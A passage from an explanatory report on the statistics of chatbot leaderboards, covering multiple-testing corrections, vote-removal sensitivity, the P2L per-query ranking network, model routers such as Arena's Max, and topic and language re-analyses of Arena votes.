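All these figures assume independent votes. Lee checked whether votes on repeated queries were correlated in the Arena data and found almost no effect, because few queries were repeated. Votes by the same person may also be correlated. If each person casts five votes in a category and those votes have a correlation of 0.1, each vote adds less information, and the number needed rises from 785 to about 1,100.

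### Testing twenty categories

If two models are equally good in every category, testing for a difference in each of 20 categories at the 5% level produces one false positive on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Overlap between categories changes that chance but not the average. Testing all 45 pairs among the top ten models in the same 20 categories takes 900 comparisons, which would produce 45 false positives on average if there were no real differences.

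The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 categories, a 5% threshold becomes 0.25% for each test, and the chance of any false positive is then at most 5%, even if the categories overlap. Detecting a true win rate of 55% with 80% power then takes about 1,490 votes in the category instead of 785.

Holm's correction gives the same protection and finds more. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, where a p-value is the chance of a result at least this lopsided if the models are equal. With five tests, it compares the smallest p-value with 5%/5, the next with 5%/4, and so on, and stops at the first failure. Here are five invented categories with 1,000 votes each:

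| Category | Wins for A | p-value | Holm's threshold | Real difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 550 | 0.0016 | 0.0100 | Yes |
| Creative writing | 460 | 0.0114 | 0.0125 | Yes |
| Mathematics | 538 | 0.0163 | 0.0167 | Yes |
| Law | 533 | 0.0369 | 0.0250 | Not established |
| Medicine | 509 | 0.5693 | 0.0500 | Not established |

Without a correction, four categories would count as finds. Bonferroni would keep only code, because it holds every category to the first threshold.

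The same idea works for ranks. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) describes a procedure that applies Holm's correction to the tests between all pairs of models, then counts the differences that remain significant to get a range for each model's rank. With a Bonferroni correction, each of the 100 ranges from Avelar Menendez and colleagues would need 99.95% confidence instead of 95%. Grok-4's first place on specificity might hold at that level, but they don't report whether it does.

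A programmer who decides to look only at code, before seeing any results, is making one test and needs no correction.

### Why the votes that suggest a category can't confirm it

When the same votes are used to find a difference and to estimate its size, the estimate tends to be too large, even if the difference is real. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Suppose A's true win rate on legal questions is 52%, and there are 400 votes. The observed rate must reach about 54.9% to pass the 5% test, which happens only 12% of the time. When it does, the observed rate averages about 56%. A report that includes only the categories that pass will therefore show A leading by about 43 rating points on average, when the true lead is 14.

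Searching for categories in the same votes used to test them, as Zhong's algorithm does, makes false positives even more likely. A Bonferroni correction helps if the number of tests is known, but an algorithm that writes its own predicates could have written countless others, so that number is unknown.

The researcher can solve this problem by setting aside a random part of the votes and searching the rest freely. They write down the chosen predicates and the predicted winner for each before a labeller applies the predicates to the held-out votes. Chance patterns in the held-out votes did not influence which predicates were chosen, so in the legal example the held-out win rate will average 52%, not 56%. If the researcher carries three predicates forward, they correct for three tests, however many predicates the search tried.

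The split should keep all votes by one person, and all copies of a query, on the same side. Otherwise a predicate that reflects one heavy voter's tastes can pass the test because that person's votes are on both sides. The researcher can also check the held-out votes only once. If a predicate fails and they reword it to fit those votes, the votes have become part of the search.

The drawback is a smaller sample. Half of the 1,328 decisive votes between Llama 3 and Opus is 664, and if 30% of those were on code, the test would have about 200 votes. That is enough to detect a win rate of 40% with 80% power, but not a win rate of 45%.

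Where people can still collect votes, new ones can serve the same purpose. Lee analyses a two-stage plan that uses a small first round to look for the kinds of query with the largest differences, then puts most of the remaining votes on those. For 20 kinds of query, the suggested first round is at least 30 votes on each. The plan helps only if a few kinds account for most of the difference between the models. Lee proves that if the difference is spread thinly over all kinds, no allocation does much better than collecting votes in proportion to how often each kind naturally occurs. With 30 votes, the margin of error is 18 percentage points, so the first round will miss many moderate differences.

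### How few votes can change a ranking

Huang and colleagues approached uncertainty differently, by looking for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader. They couldn't try every combination, so they estimated how much each vote affects the gap between two models. They then removed the votes with the largest effect and refitted the ratings to confirm that the order had changed.

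Removing two of 57,477 Arena votes was enough to replace one version of GPT-4 with another at the top of the ranking. In those two votes, GPT-4 had lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Results that are improbable under a Bradley–Terry model affect its fit the most. When a model with a 95% chance of winning loses, its result is 0.95 wins below expectation, compared with 0.5 for a loss to an equal rival.

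If two votes can reverse the order of two models, the models were practically tied, and a ranking with intervals should treat them as tied. When Huang and colleagues used Arena's interval-based ranks, changing the set of models in first place took 29 votes. The original leader stayed first in 77 of 100 trials when they removed 1% of the votes at random, and in 97% of trials when they removed 0.1%.

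A small percentage of votes needed to erase a lead can also be misleading, because this percentage falls as the data grow, even when the statistical evidence is equally strong. In a contest between two models with n votes, a lead that just passes the 5% test is 1.96 × √n more wins than losses, and removing that many wins erases it. This is 39 votes out of 400, or 10%, but 196 out of 10,000, or 2%.

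*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extended the method to adding and reversing votes. On the same 57,477 votes, its search changed the leader by removing five votes or reversing three. Huang and colleagues needed only two removals, so such searches don't always find the smallest number. Across seven datasets, making one model overtake another by more than their intervals took about 13 times as many changes on average. Random changes hardly affected the order.

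Removing a model changed the rankings far more. The most influential of the 64 models had taken part in only 6.2% of the votes, but when Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed it and those votes, 28 other models changed rank, one of them by ten places.

These methods are useful for category results because they identify which votes to read. If a lead on legal questions depends on three votes, a person can check in a few minutes whether those queries are about law.

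### Several votes from the same person

A win rate measures how often people prefer a model, but not how strongly. Suppose 18% of users strongly favour A and choose it 90% of the time, while the other 82% slightly favour B and choose A 40% of the time. A wins 49% overall, so its rating is 7 points below B's. But calculating the rating gap for each user and averaging the gaps puts A ahead by 11 points, because the minority's preference is so strong. If each user votes only once, no number of users is enough to distinguish this case from one where every user chooses A 49% of the time.

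A second vote from each person on the same task separates the two cases. Both votes go to A 24% of the time with identical users and 28% of the time with the divided users. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) worked out how many repeats are needed to rank models by average strength of preference. For the best methods, halving the smallest gap between models adds only a fixed number of repeats per person and task. A simpler method, which estimates each person's preference and averages the results, needs about four times as many.

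One of their methods chooses the number of repeats at random, and in simulations it needed an average of 1 to 2.24 repeats. They also built a test from Arena data by sorting queries into 30 clusters and deriving preferences for five models from the votes in each cluster. When they changed the mix of clusters to make the problem harder, the simpler method needed many more repeats, while the number the other methods needed hardly changed.

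Existing Arena votes can't supply these repeats. Aiyer and Shao cite an early dataset of 240,000 votes from 90,000 people, an average of fewer than three each, and most people don't enter the same task again with the same two models. The theory also assumes that repeated votes are independent, but someone who sees the same two answers again will probably remember which one they chose, so a site would have to generate new answers each time. The ordinary win rate is still the right measure for a user who only wants to know which model will more often give the better answer on code.

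## Prompt-to-Leaderboard: predicting a ranking for each query

Some kinds of query are too rare to get enough votes for their own ranking. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SQL, a language for searching databases. A stable ranking takes about 3,000 to 5,000 votes, but only 0.6% of Arena's votes were on SQL, so Arena would need 500,000 to 830,000 votes in all to rank models on SQL.

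Comparing two models directly takes far more votes. At the same rate, the 9.2 million votes that Arena had in November 2026 would include about 55,000 on SQL, which is less than one for each of the 90,951 pairs of models on the list.

Frick's team, which included Chiang and Angelopoulos from Arena, predicted the rankings instead. They used up to 1.5 million Arena votes to train a language model that reads a query and outputs a Bradley–Terry score for each of 130 chatbots. The system, usually called P2L, can rank all 130 for any query, including one that nobody has voted on.

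### How the network learns from votes

A language model normally ends in a layer that gives a score to every possible next word. P2L has a different last layer, which gives one number per chatbot. Write θ_i(z) for the score of chatbot i on query z. The predicted chance that i beats j on that query is

P(i beats j on z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_i(z) − θ_j(z)))).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, except that the scores now depend on the query. Training minimises the same loss as in Zhong and colleagues' regression,

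loss = −Σ log P(the winner beats the loser on the query),

summed over all the votes.

Suppose the network gives chatbot A a 90% chance of beating B on a query about SQL. If A wins, training raises A's score and lowers B's, both only slightly, because the predicted chance of that result was already high. If B wins, training pushes the scores in the opposite direction, nine times as strongly. Each vote compares only two chatbots on one query, but the same network produces the scores for every query, so the adjustment also shifts the scores on similar queries. A vote on one SQL question therefore helps predict the result on the next, and votes on other programming questions probably help too.

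P2L predicts a ranking from the text of the query, without a list of predicates or tags. The ranking can depend on anything in that text, including combinations of properties that nobody has named, but the output doesn't show which properties affected it.

### A ranking for one firm's queries

A firm that wants to choose between two chatbots can run P2L on a sample of its own queries and average the predicted win rates. Here is an invented firm whose staff mostly write SQL:

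| Kind of query | Share of the firm's queries | Predicted gap, A minus B | A's predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | 50% | −100 | 36% |
| Summaries of reports | 30% | +40 | 56% |
| Emails to clients | 20% | +80 | 61% |
| All queries | 100% | −21 | 47% |

The firm doesn't need to sort its queries into kinds, as the table does for clarity. For n queries, the predicted win rate is

W_ij = (1/n) × Σ P(i beats j on z_k),

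where z_k is the k-th query in the sample. This is the weighted average from the first section with every query as its own category. To rank more than two chatbots, P2L's users calculate W for every pair and fit ordinary Bradley–Terry ratings to the results, as if voters had produced them. The same method gives one person a ranking based on their chat history.

The main advantage is that the firm does not need votes on its own queries. But the predictions reflect the preferences of Arena's voters, so a firm that cares more about correct SQL than about a clear explanation of it would need a different set of judgements.

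### Tests on held-out votes

Frick and colleagues tested P2L on 41,507 votes that they had kept out of training, and it predicted the winners better than the overall ranking did. Using held-out votes was important because a network with billions of parameters could easily memorise chance patterns in its training votes.

Next, the researchers checked whether P2L could reproduce Arena's category rankings. They averaged its predictions over a sample of queries from a category and compared the result with the ranking from actual votes. Samples of 100 to 250 queries were enough to reproduce that ranking.

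A sample of 250 queries cannot replace 5,000 votes, because it only specifies the kind of query to rank the chatbots on. The evidence about the chatbots still comes from the votes used to train the network. P2L's predictions can also be checked this way only in categories with enough votes for a reliable ranking of their own. P2L is least needed in those categories, and its predictions may be worse in rare ones.

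### Sending each query to the predicted best model

The most demanding test used P2L as a router, a program that chooses a model for each query and returns that model's answer. The router picks the model with the highest P2L score for the query. Because the predicted chance of winning depends only on the difference between two models' scores, this model has the best predicted chance against any opponent.

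Routing queries between two models with different strengths can beat using either model alone. The invented firm's router would send SQL to B and everything else to A. Against B alone, it would tie on SQL and win more than half of the other queries, for an overall win rate of 54%, or a lead of 28 points. Against A alone, it would win 57%, a lead of 49 points.

If one model were the best choice for every query, no router could beat it. A router that beats the best single model is therefore evidence that the models' ranking changes from query to query.

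In January 2025, Frick and colleagues entered their router on Arena as if it were a single chatbot. It reached first place with a rating of 1,389, 25 points above the best single model's 1,364, which corresponds to a win rate of 53.6%. When the researchers compared entrants by their worst category instead of overall rating, the router led by 51 points, which is consistent with it switching to a different model wherever one was weak.

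The test had 8,616 votes. If all of them were decisive votes on this router, the margin on its rating was about ±7 points. Combining that with a similar margin for the best single model gives about ±10 for the difference, so the 25-point lead is unlikely to be due to chance. The result also avoids the winner's curse, because the router had to choose a model before anyone voted on the answer.

But a router's lead doesn't show which categories produced it. The lead also depends on voters' tastes, including any preference for longer or more attractively formatted answers. To check P2L against something other than votes, Frick and colleagues ran it on LiveBench, a benchmark whose questions have objectively correct answers, so a pleasing style doesn't raise the score.

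### When category differences affect the choice

A difference between categories matters to a user only if it changes which model is best. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, give a formula that makes this precise. Suppose a router knows only a query's category. Write w_c for the share of queries in category c and a_mc for model m's accuracy there. The highest accuracy any such router can reach is

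Σ w_c × (the largest a_mc in category c).

The benefit of knowing the category is this figure minus the accuracy of the best single model.

Suppose two invented models, A and B, answer questions from two equally common categories. A answers 80% of code questions and 60% of history questions correctly, while B answers 70% of each. Both have an overall accuracy of 70%, but using A for code and B for history gives 75%. If A instead got 80% on code and 71% on history, it would be the better choice for both. Its lead would still vary widely, from 10 percentage points on code to 1 on history, but knowing a question's category would not help someone who only wants to choose the better model.

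### Comparing o1-mini with GPT-4o

For comparing two models, the useful output of P2L is the predicted gap between them on each query. In an example with OpenAI's o1-mini and GPT-4o, Frick and colleagues grouped queries by topic and calculated a ranking for each group. o1-mini ranked above GPT-4o on arithmetic and below it on horror stories. This agrees with Arena's own finding that o1-mini was strong at mathematics and poor at creative writing, although both results come from Arena votes.

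The grouping is necessary because P2L outputs only 130 numbers for each query, with no explanation. A user who sees that one chatbot is 60 points ahead can't tell whether the query's topic, length or tone is responsible. One could also sort thousands of queries by the predicted gap and have a language model describe the queries at each end, much as Zhong's algorithm does with its directions.

P2L also predicts the result for a category rather than counting votes. A prediction that A will win 60% of contests on horror stories might rest on thousands of votes on such stories, or on a few hundred votes on fiction in general. In both cases, P2L gives a score without an uncertainty range. Avelar Menendez and colleagues warn that routing by such scores can cause unnecessary switching between models that the votes can't distinguish. A user who has narrowed the choice to two models and one category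 can check the prediction against new votes.

A tie also needs care, because it may reflect missing data rather than equal ability. When few votes cover a kind of query, the network's predictions will tend to stay close to the models' overall ratings, so two models that are level overall may come out level on that kind of query as well.

P2L also needs votes on both models, because its last layer has one output for each chatbot in the training data. The early 2025 network can't compare Muse Wonder with Claude Opus 5.5, because it is older than both. The team published its code, so anyone with recent votes could train a new version, but they would have to retrain it as new models arrived.

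Larger versions of the network generally predicted better. Frick and colleagues report that the improvement follows a power law, so each doubling in size reduces the error by roughly the same proportion. But the version with 1.5 billion parameters did better than this trend predicts. The trend is therefore only a rough guide to how much a larger network would help, and small differences in performance between versions may have little to do with their size.

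### Arena's own router

Arena now offers a router called Max, which was announced in *Introducing Max* in February 2026 and built on more than 5 million votes. Like a router based on P2L, Max sends each query to the model predicted to do best, but the announcement doesn't name P2L or explain the algorithm.

Arena tested one version anonymously under the name "theta-hat". It came first overall, with a rating of 1,500, and in all the major categories, including code, mathematics and expert queries. A second version, "arcstride", took the models' speed into account. It scored 1,495 and began its answers more than 16 seconds sooner than the next-best model. Losing 5 points lowers the win rate against a given opponent by less than one percentage point, so most users would probably accept that for a faster response.

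A router that knew only a query's category could at best tie with the leading model in that category. If theta-hat really beat the best model on code, it must have found differences between kinds of code query. Its first places within categories are only a hint of this, because Arena gives neither the size of the leads nor their margins of error.

At its launch, Max worked only with text in one-to-one chats, according to Arena's help page. Arena's *Multimodal Max* describes its extension to search, images and web development in May 2026. The figures for Vision Arena, where users ask about pictures, show how much switching can be worth:

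- Max sent 62% of the queries to one model, a version of GPT-5.2.
- Sending the other 38% elsewhere raised its rating by 12 points.
- Max ended up 3 points ahead of the best single model.

The last two figures are consistent if the favoured model was about 9 points behind the best one. Max may have chosen it so often because it was fast. A 12-point gain means a win rate of 51.7% against the favoured model. Max would tie on the 62% of queries where it used that model, so it must have won about 54.5% of the others. On those queries, the alternatives were about 32 points better on average. This moderate difference on a large minority of queries almost disappears in the overall comparison.

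A 3-point lead over the best single model corresponds to a win rate of 50.4%, and Arena doesn't say how many votes the lead is based on. In the two image-editing contests, where Arena had set Max to give up some quality for speed, Max came second, behind a model that it could have used for every query. All these comparisons are with the models that Max could choose from when Arena last trained it, so newer models may have been better.

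Developers can also use Arena's routing in their own software. Arena's API has modes called "auto", "max", "fast" and "cheap". Routing removes the need to choose a model, but it is less useful for learning how two models differ.

Arena collects the votes, trains the router and publishes the ranking in which the router competes, so evidence from outside the company would be better.

### P2L against 20 other routers

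In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 21 routing methods, including P2L, on five benchmarks. The benchmarks use marks for correct answers instead of votes, and a router's accuracy is the average mark of the models it chooses. For comparison, the researchers calculated the accuracy of an oracle, a hypothetical router that has the marks in advance and always picks the best answer.

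Nearest neighbours, one of the simplest methods, involves hardly any training. It finds the past queries most similar to the new one and picks the model that did best on them.

| Benchmark | P2L | Nearest neighbours | Best router | Best router's distance from the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouterBench | 80.3% | 80.4% | 80.4% | 11 points |
| Nine-by-30k | 68.0% | 68.4% | 68.4% | 14 points |
| EmbedLLM | 66.4% | 67.2% | 67.5% | 30 points |
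| R2-Bench | 81.6% | 82.1% | 82.1% | 13 points |
| CARROT/SPROUT | 86.3% | 86.8% | 86.9% | 11 points |

P2L came tenth on average, but the leading methods' scores differed very little. The gains from routing also seem to have been small. Two methods scored exactly 80.27% on RouterBench with several ways of encoding the queries, and repeatedly scored 67.34% on Nine-by-30k, probably because they sent every query to the same model. If so, P2L scored only 0.04 percentage points higher than that model on RouterBench and 0.6 higher on Nine-by-30k.

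Lu and colleagues conclude that routers mostly learn which models are strong in general, rather than which model suits a particular query. The routers kept choosing the strongest model even on hard queries, where the few correct answers were spread more evenly among the models. Hard queries were a minority on every benchmark but accounted for 53% to 81% of the gap between the routers and the oracle.

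This doesn't refute the January 2025 result. Lu and colleagues trained P2L's method on correct and incorrect answers, so they didn't test the network that Frick's team had trained on votes. In the main comparison, they also left the language model unchanged and trained only the part that turns an encoded query into scores. Votes can also show differences that a benchmark can't detect, because a voter may prefer one of two correct answers that a benchmark would mark equally.

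Lu and colleagues checked whether fuller training would help. They trained the whole network for eight methods, including P2L, and increased the data from 23,027 queries to 302,371. When they also used a larger language model, average accuracy rose by 1.24 points to 69.4%. Nearest neighbours also reached 69.4% with the additional data and the larger model, but without training the network.

### Most of the gain comes from broad categories

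*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a second large comparison, helps to explain why such different methods perform alike. It tested ten routing methods, not including P2L, with 33 models and 21 datasets. Strengths differed clearly among 20 small models. Some led in mathematics and others in code, but none led everywhere.

The researchers then compared the routers with a rule that sends every query in a dataset to the best model for that dataset. The leading routers came close to this rule's performance. Li, Zhang and colleagues suggest that much of the benefit of routing comes from telling apart broad domains, such as mathematics and code, and little from finer distinctions.

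This is an argument for using category leaderboards to compare two models. A user who mostly asks about code and picks the top model for code may already get most of the benefit a router could offer. The argument is weaker for Arena's categories, because each of these datasets contains one kind of question and its label is known. Some of the small models were also specialists, such as Qwen-Coder, so they may differ from each other more across broad domains than the leading chatbots do.

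With 13 larger models, the best method was up to 4% more accurate than GPT-5, the best single model, but several methods didn't beat GPT-5. The commercial router OpenRouter did 24.7% worse, although it chose from its own set of models, so the result doesn't measure its routing method alone. *RouterArena* (2025), an earlier comparison of 12 routers, found that none was best in every respect and that commercial routers tended to be more accurate than open-source ones but cost much more.

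### How much room is left

The distance from the oracle makes it look as if far better routers should be possible. Shihab and colleagues measured it for eight small models on four benchmarks, with 200 to 300 questions each:

| Benchmark | Best single model | Oracle | Gain of the best router | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 87.3% | 97.0% | 1.4 points | 14.4% |
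| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 65.7% | 93.7% | 2.6 points | 9.3% |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 66.0% | 86.0% | 1.5 points | 7.5% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 60.7% | 91.3% | 2.3 points | 7.5% |

But lucky guesses also raise an oracle's accuracy. If eight models guessed independently on a question with four options, at least one would be right 90% of the time, and the oracle's answer would count as correct. No router could predict which model would guess right. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, so part of the oracle's gain is probably out of reach for any router. Lu and colleagues tested for a related problem, random variation between attempts, by asking each model the same question ten times and using the majority result. The oracle's accuracy fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, so this variation explains little of the gap. The test doesn't detect models that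 consistently give the right answer for a bad reason.

Shihab and colleagues also asked whether routing had beaten the best single model at all. They fixed a set of 11 policies in advance, eight that each always used a single model and three that were real routers, and calculated a 95% range for the gain of the best one. On every benchmark the range started at zero and reached between 12 and 21 percentage points, so the data can't rule out either no gain or a large one.

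They point out that a failed router doesn't prove that a query contains no useful information about which model will do best, since another method might find it. A router's success is therefore stronger evidence than its failure. The lead of Frick's router on Arena supports the view that models really do differ from query to query, while the small gains on benchmarks show only that current methods have trouble predicting differences finer than broad domains.

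## The same public votes re-analysed by topic and by language

The routing experiments suggest that models differ mainly between broad domains, such as mathematics and code. Two studies looked for other differences in the same set of public votes and reached very different conclusions. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, sorted the votes into 53 topics and found that the models' order changes a great deal in some of them. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, found that sorting by task type hardly helps to predict votes, while sorting by language helps enormously.

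### What Arena released

The votes date from April to July 2025. Arena published 135,634 of them, on 53 models, with the conversations, the language of each query and tags for properties such as code and creative writing. Avelar Menendez and colleagues took their ranks for ten tags from this release, and Haghtalab and colleagues built their simulated users from it. When these studies agree, the agreement may come from chance patterns in the votes they share.

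Voters named a winner 72.5% of the time, or in about 98,000 votes. If these were spread evenly over 53 models and 53 topics, each model would have about 70 decisive votes per topic, with a margin of error of 12 percentage points.

About 30% of the votes are on follow-up queries, where both new models receive the previous winning answer as context. According to LMArena, Gemini models did worse on follow-ups than on opening queries, but the drop was smaller when the previous answer had also come from a Gemini model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on follow-ups. Someone who uses one model for a whole conversation may therefore see different strengths from those reflected in the votes.

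The release doesn't identify the voters. Voting is also optional, so the data reflect who chooses to use Arena and who then votes, as *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) points out.

### From 400 clusters to 53 topics

Clustering the queries directly would tend to group those that share words, even if their purposes differ. To avoid this, Jung and colleagues had GPT-5 mini describe the subject and purpose of each query in a short English phrase or sentence. They converted these descriptions into embeddings and grouped them with k-means, which starts with k centre points, then repeatedly assigns each embedding to its nearest centre and moves each centre to the mean of its group until the groups stop changing.

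The researchers tried values of k, the number of clusters, from 100 to 600 and settled on 400, or about 340 votes per cluster. With more clusters, each one is more specific but contains fewer votes, so it is harder to tell the models apart.

GPT-5.2 then arranged the clusters into topics, and the topics into broad areas such as software development and everyday life. The automatic grouping put subjects of very different breadth on the same level, so the researchers corrected it by hand. They added 10% of the higher-level categories and moved 52 clusters (13%) to a different category. The final version has eight areas and 53 topics.

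To see how much the results depended on these choices, they repeated the procedure twice for each of six values of k. They checked whether the same queries ended up in the topics whose rankings differed most, or least, from the overall ranking. The runs agreed on 86% of queries, compared with about 52% expected by chance. This is good evidence that the pattern doesn't depend on one particular clustering, but it can't rule out chance in the votes, because every run used the same votes.

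Programming and AI topics make up about 30% of the queries. The question of how many r's are in "strawberry" appears 205 times. More than 1,000 queries are only greetings, and voters picked a winner on 79% of these, slightly more often than on other queries. Jung and colleagues regard these choices as arbitrary noise. If they are, each model should win about half its greeting contests, but the win rates aren't reported, and voters may prefer some replies to others.

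### Topics that change the order

For each topic, the researchers ranked the models by win rate and compared the result with the overall ranking using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and averages 0 if they are unrelated. The last column below converts the correlation into the typical difference, in places, between a model's two ranks, assuming all 53 models count.

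| Topic | Correlation with the overall ranking | Typical difference in rank |
|---|---|---|
| Applied engineering, home maintenance, servers and storage | over 0.93 | under 6 places |
| Simple queries and quick facts | 0.76 | 11 places |
| Web front ends | 0.70 | 12 places |
| Data processing and analysis | 0.60 | 14 places |

Part of this variation may be due to chance, which alone would move many models by several places when each has only about 70 votes. To limit this, Jung and colleagues smoothed the win rates, pulling those based on few votes towards a typical value. They don't say what that value was. If it was the model's own overall win rate, the smoothing would make the rankings for topics with few votes resemble the overall ranking, which could explain why narrow topics such as home maintenance have the highest correlations.

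They also ranked the models by raw win rate, which doesn't correct for weak opponents.

This time, Claude models did surprisingly well in data processing, the topic in which Llama 3 had its best but inconclusive result in 2024. None of the eight Claude models in the data was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. Five models drawn at random from the 53 would include three or more Claudes about 2% of the time. But the researchers picked this topic as the most unusual of 53 topics, and 53 random draws would be expected to produce about one such result. Still, a random draw overstates how likely chance is to produce this result, because models from outside the top 20 would tend to stay out of the top five even with noisy votes. The Claude result is probably real, and new votes on data processing could settle the question.

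The researchers also asked GPT-4o-mini to explain why the winning answers had won, and it attributed Claude's wins to correctness and precision with structured data. These explanations add little evidence, because the instructions told the model which answer had won, and it would probably have given a plausible reason for the opposite result too.

The evidence for MiniMax-M1, from the Chinese company MiniMax, is much stronger. It ranked 19th overall but first in mathematics, where it won 138 contests and lost 30, a win rate of 82% with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The researchers compared each model's win rate in a topic with its win rate everywhere else, and divided the difference by its standard error. The result for MiniMax-M1 in mathematics exceeds 8. A Bonferroni correction for all 2,809 possible comparisons (53 models in 53 topics) would require only 4.3.

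MiniMax-M1 also won 95% of its contests on algebra questions and 92% on advanced number theory, with scores of 5.43 and 4.16 respectively. Correcting for a search through all 400 clusters raises the threshold to about 4.7, which only the algebra score exceeds. The overall ranking was a poor guide to this model for somebody who needed help with mathematics in mid-2025.

### Did voters choose the correct answer?

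A high win rate in mathematics could mean that a model gets more answers right, or that it explains them in a way voters like. Jung and colleagues tried to separate the two. They had GPT-5.2 pick out the 2,773 queries with a definite answer from the 8,035 that Arena had tagged as mathematics. GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash then each judged whether the two answers to each query were correct. The researchers kept the 2,143 contests on which both judges agreed.

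| Contests in which | Share | Approximate number | What voters did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers were correct | 67% | 1,436 | Named a winner 56% of the time |
| Only one answer was correct | 23% | 493 | Chose the correct one 74% of the time |
| Neither answer was correct | 10% | 214 | Not reported |

Voters chose the correct answer in 74% of the 493 contests, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. The researchers don't say whether the other 26% include ties, so voters may have preferred a wrong answer less often than that. Voters' mistakes tended to involve complicated formulas and calculations that need precision, such as taxes, discount rates and square roots.

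The judges could also be wrong. Keeping only the contests they agree on removes many of their mistakes, but it probably also removes the hardest questions, where voters may do worst.

In most decisive votes in this sample, the two answers did not differ in correctness. Voters named a winner in about 800 contests where both answers were right, compared with at most 493 where only one was. The 800 choices may still be sensible, since one correct explanation can be much clearer than another. Their effect on a rating depends on whether they consistently favour one model.

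Suppose models A and B answer 100 questions. Only A is right on 15, only B is right on 5, and on the other 80 they are both right or both wrong. Voters name a winner on 56% of those 80 and on all 20 questions that only one model got right.

| How voters choose | A's win rate | A's rating gap to B |
|---|---|---|
| Always pick the only correct answer; otherwise split evenly | 57.7% | +54 |
| Pick the only correct answer 74% of the time; otherwise split evenly | 53.7% | +26 |
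| Pick the only correct answer 74% of the time; otherwise favour B by 60 to 40 | 46.8% | −22 |

A answers 10 more questions correctly than B in every row, but ranks below B in the last row. A mathematics leaderboard is therefore a better guide to which answers people like than to which are right. MiniMax-M1 ranked high in both votes and accuracy, coming first and fourth respectively.

People also miss errors outside Arena's mathematics category. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes a check of chatbot conversations that found at least one mistake in 9 of 12 answers with factual claims. In two cases, the user had picked the answer with the most mistakes. Another user dismissed correct answers about the safety of COVID vaccines as propaganda.

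Disputed political questions often have no correct answer to check against. Jung and colleagues found 1,158 such queries among those on history and geopolitics, and used three language models to decide whether each answer took a side or presented several views. About 6% of the answers took a side. These won 54% of their 81 decisive contests against answers that didn't. The margin of error is about 11 points, so voters could have had a moderate preference for either kind of answer. Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, ranked 16 places lower on these queries than overall. It also took sides more often than any other model, but the researchers warn that its sample is small.

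### Letting users weight the topics

The researchers then built a tool that ranks the models for a chosen mix of topics. Users select topics from a tree, leave out subtopics that don't concern them, and give more weight to those that matter most. The ranking updates as they make these choices. It shows each model's win rate in every chosen topic, and users can click on a result to see its error range and the queries behind it.

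This applies the weighted average from the first section, but weights by the user's own mix of queries instead of the voters'. A firm could use it without running a predictive network such as P2L, as long as its work resembles some of the 53 topics.

Ten people tried the tool, among them AI engineers, a data analyst, a security consultant and a university lecturer. In a 45-minute video interview, each person chose the best of ten models for a task such as customer service or tutoring and explained their choice.

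Several participants handled small samples well. One ignored Kimi's perfect record in a mathematics education category because it came from so few contests. Another added related topics to get more votes. A participant choosing a model for mathematics teaching left out advanced subjects, and cared little that MiniMax was bad at comparing decimal numbers, since students could do that themselves. Another, who had thought Claude Opus was the best model, found that a Gemini Pro model did better on the topics that mattered to them.

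The study shows that experienced users can work with such a tool and find it useful. The researchers had no independent measure of which model was best for each task, so they couldn't tell whether users chose better models. All ten participants had experience with AI models or comparable academic work, so the results may not carry over to other users.

### The case for sorting by language

Moondra and colleagues used 89,193 decisive votes from the same release, covering 52 models and 116 languages. They fitted one ranking to all the votes and 388 more to groups of votes that shared a language, a language family, one of Arena's ten task tags, or a combination such as Portuguese and creative writing.

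The researchers call the overall ranking misleading, partly because most votes cancel out. If A beats B in 64 contests and loses 36, the losses cancel 36 of the wins, so 72 of the 100 votes cancel. The share in the whole data set was also 72%, although the paper's summary gives it as nearly two-thirds. The researchers interpret the cancellation as a sign of groups with conflicting preferences, but the same share would cancel if all users had the same tastes and A gave the better answer 64% of the time.

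Their second argument is that the overall ranking rarely yields confident predictions. It gave the actual winner a probability of at least 70% in only about 10% of votes. A prediction of 70% requires a gap of 147 rating points, and in their own fit only 108 points separate the first model from the fifteenth. Arena also tends to pair models of similar strength, so one would expect few confident predictions whether or not users disagree.

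The paper exaggerates how close the models are. Moondra and colleagues write that the first and fiftieth models on Arena's website were 50 points apart, and convert this to a win probability of 53%. On the Elo scale, a 50-point gap gives 57%. They got 53% by using e, about 2.72, where the formula needs 10. They also apply the 53% to the votes from 2025, but in their own fit to those votes the first and fiftieth models are 268 points apart, which means the first would win about 82% of their contests.

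A ranking fitted to the votes in one language gave the winners of those votes much higher probabilities than the overall ranking did. Rankings fitted to the votes under one task tag were hardly better than the overall one. The researchers concluded, mainly from this comparison, that people who use the same language largely agree with one another, and that the disagreement is between users of different languages.

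### Why small groups seem to agree

A group needed only 50 votes to get its own ranking. Each vote compares two models, so if all 52 models took part, each would appear about twice. If a model wins both its contests, raising its score always improves the fit to the votes, so the score has no upper limit. Likewise, the score of a model that loses both has no lower limit. The ranking then "predicts" these results with near certainty because it was fitted to them.

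The size of the scores suggests that this happened. According to the paper, sorting by language increased the spread of the ratings about a hundredfold, which would take it from 277 points in the overall ranking to about 27,700. Whether the formula uses base 10 or base e, a gap that large means odds of more than 10³⁰ to 1, and no group of people prefers one chatbot to another that consistently.

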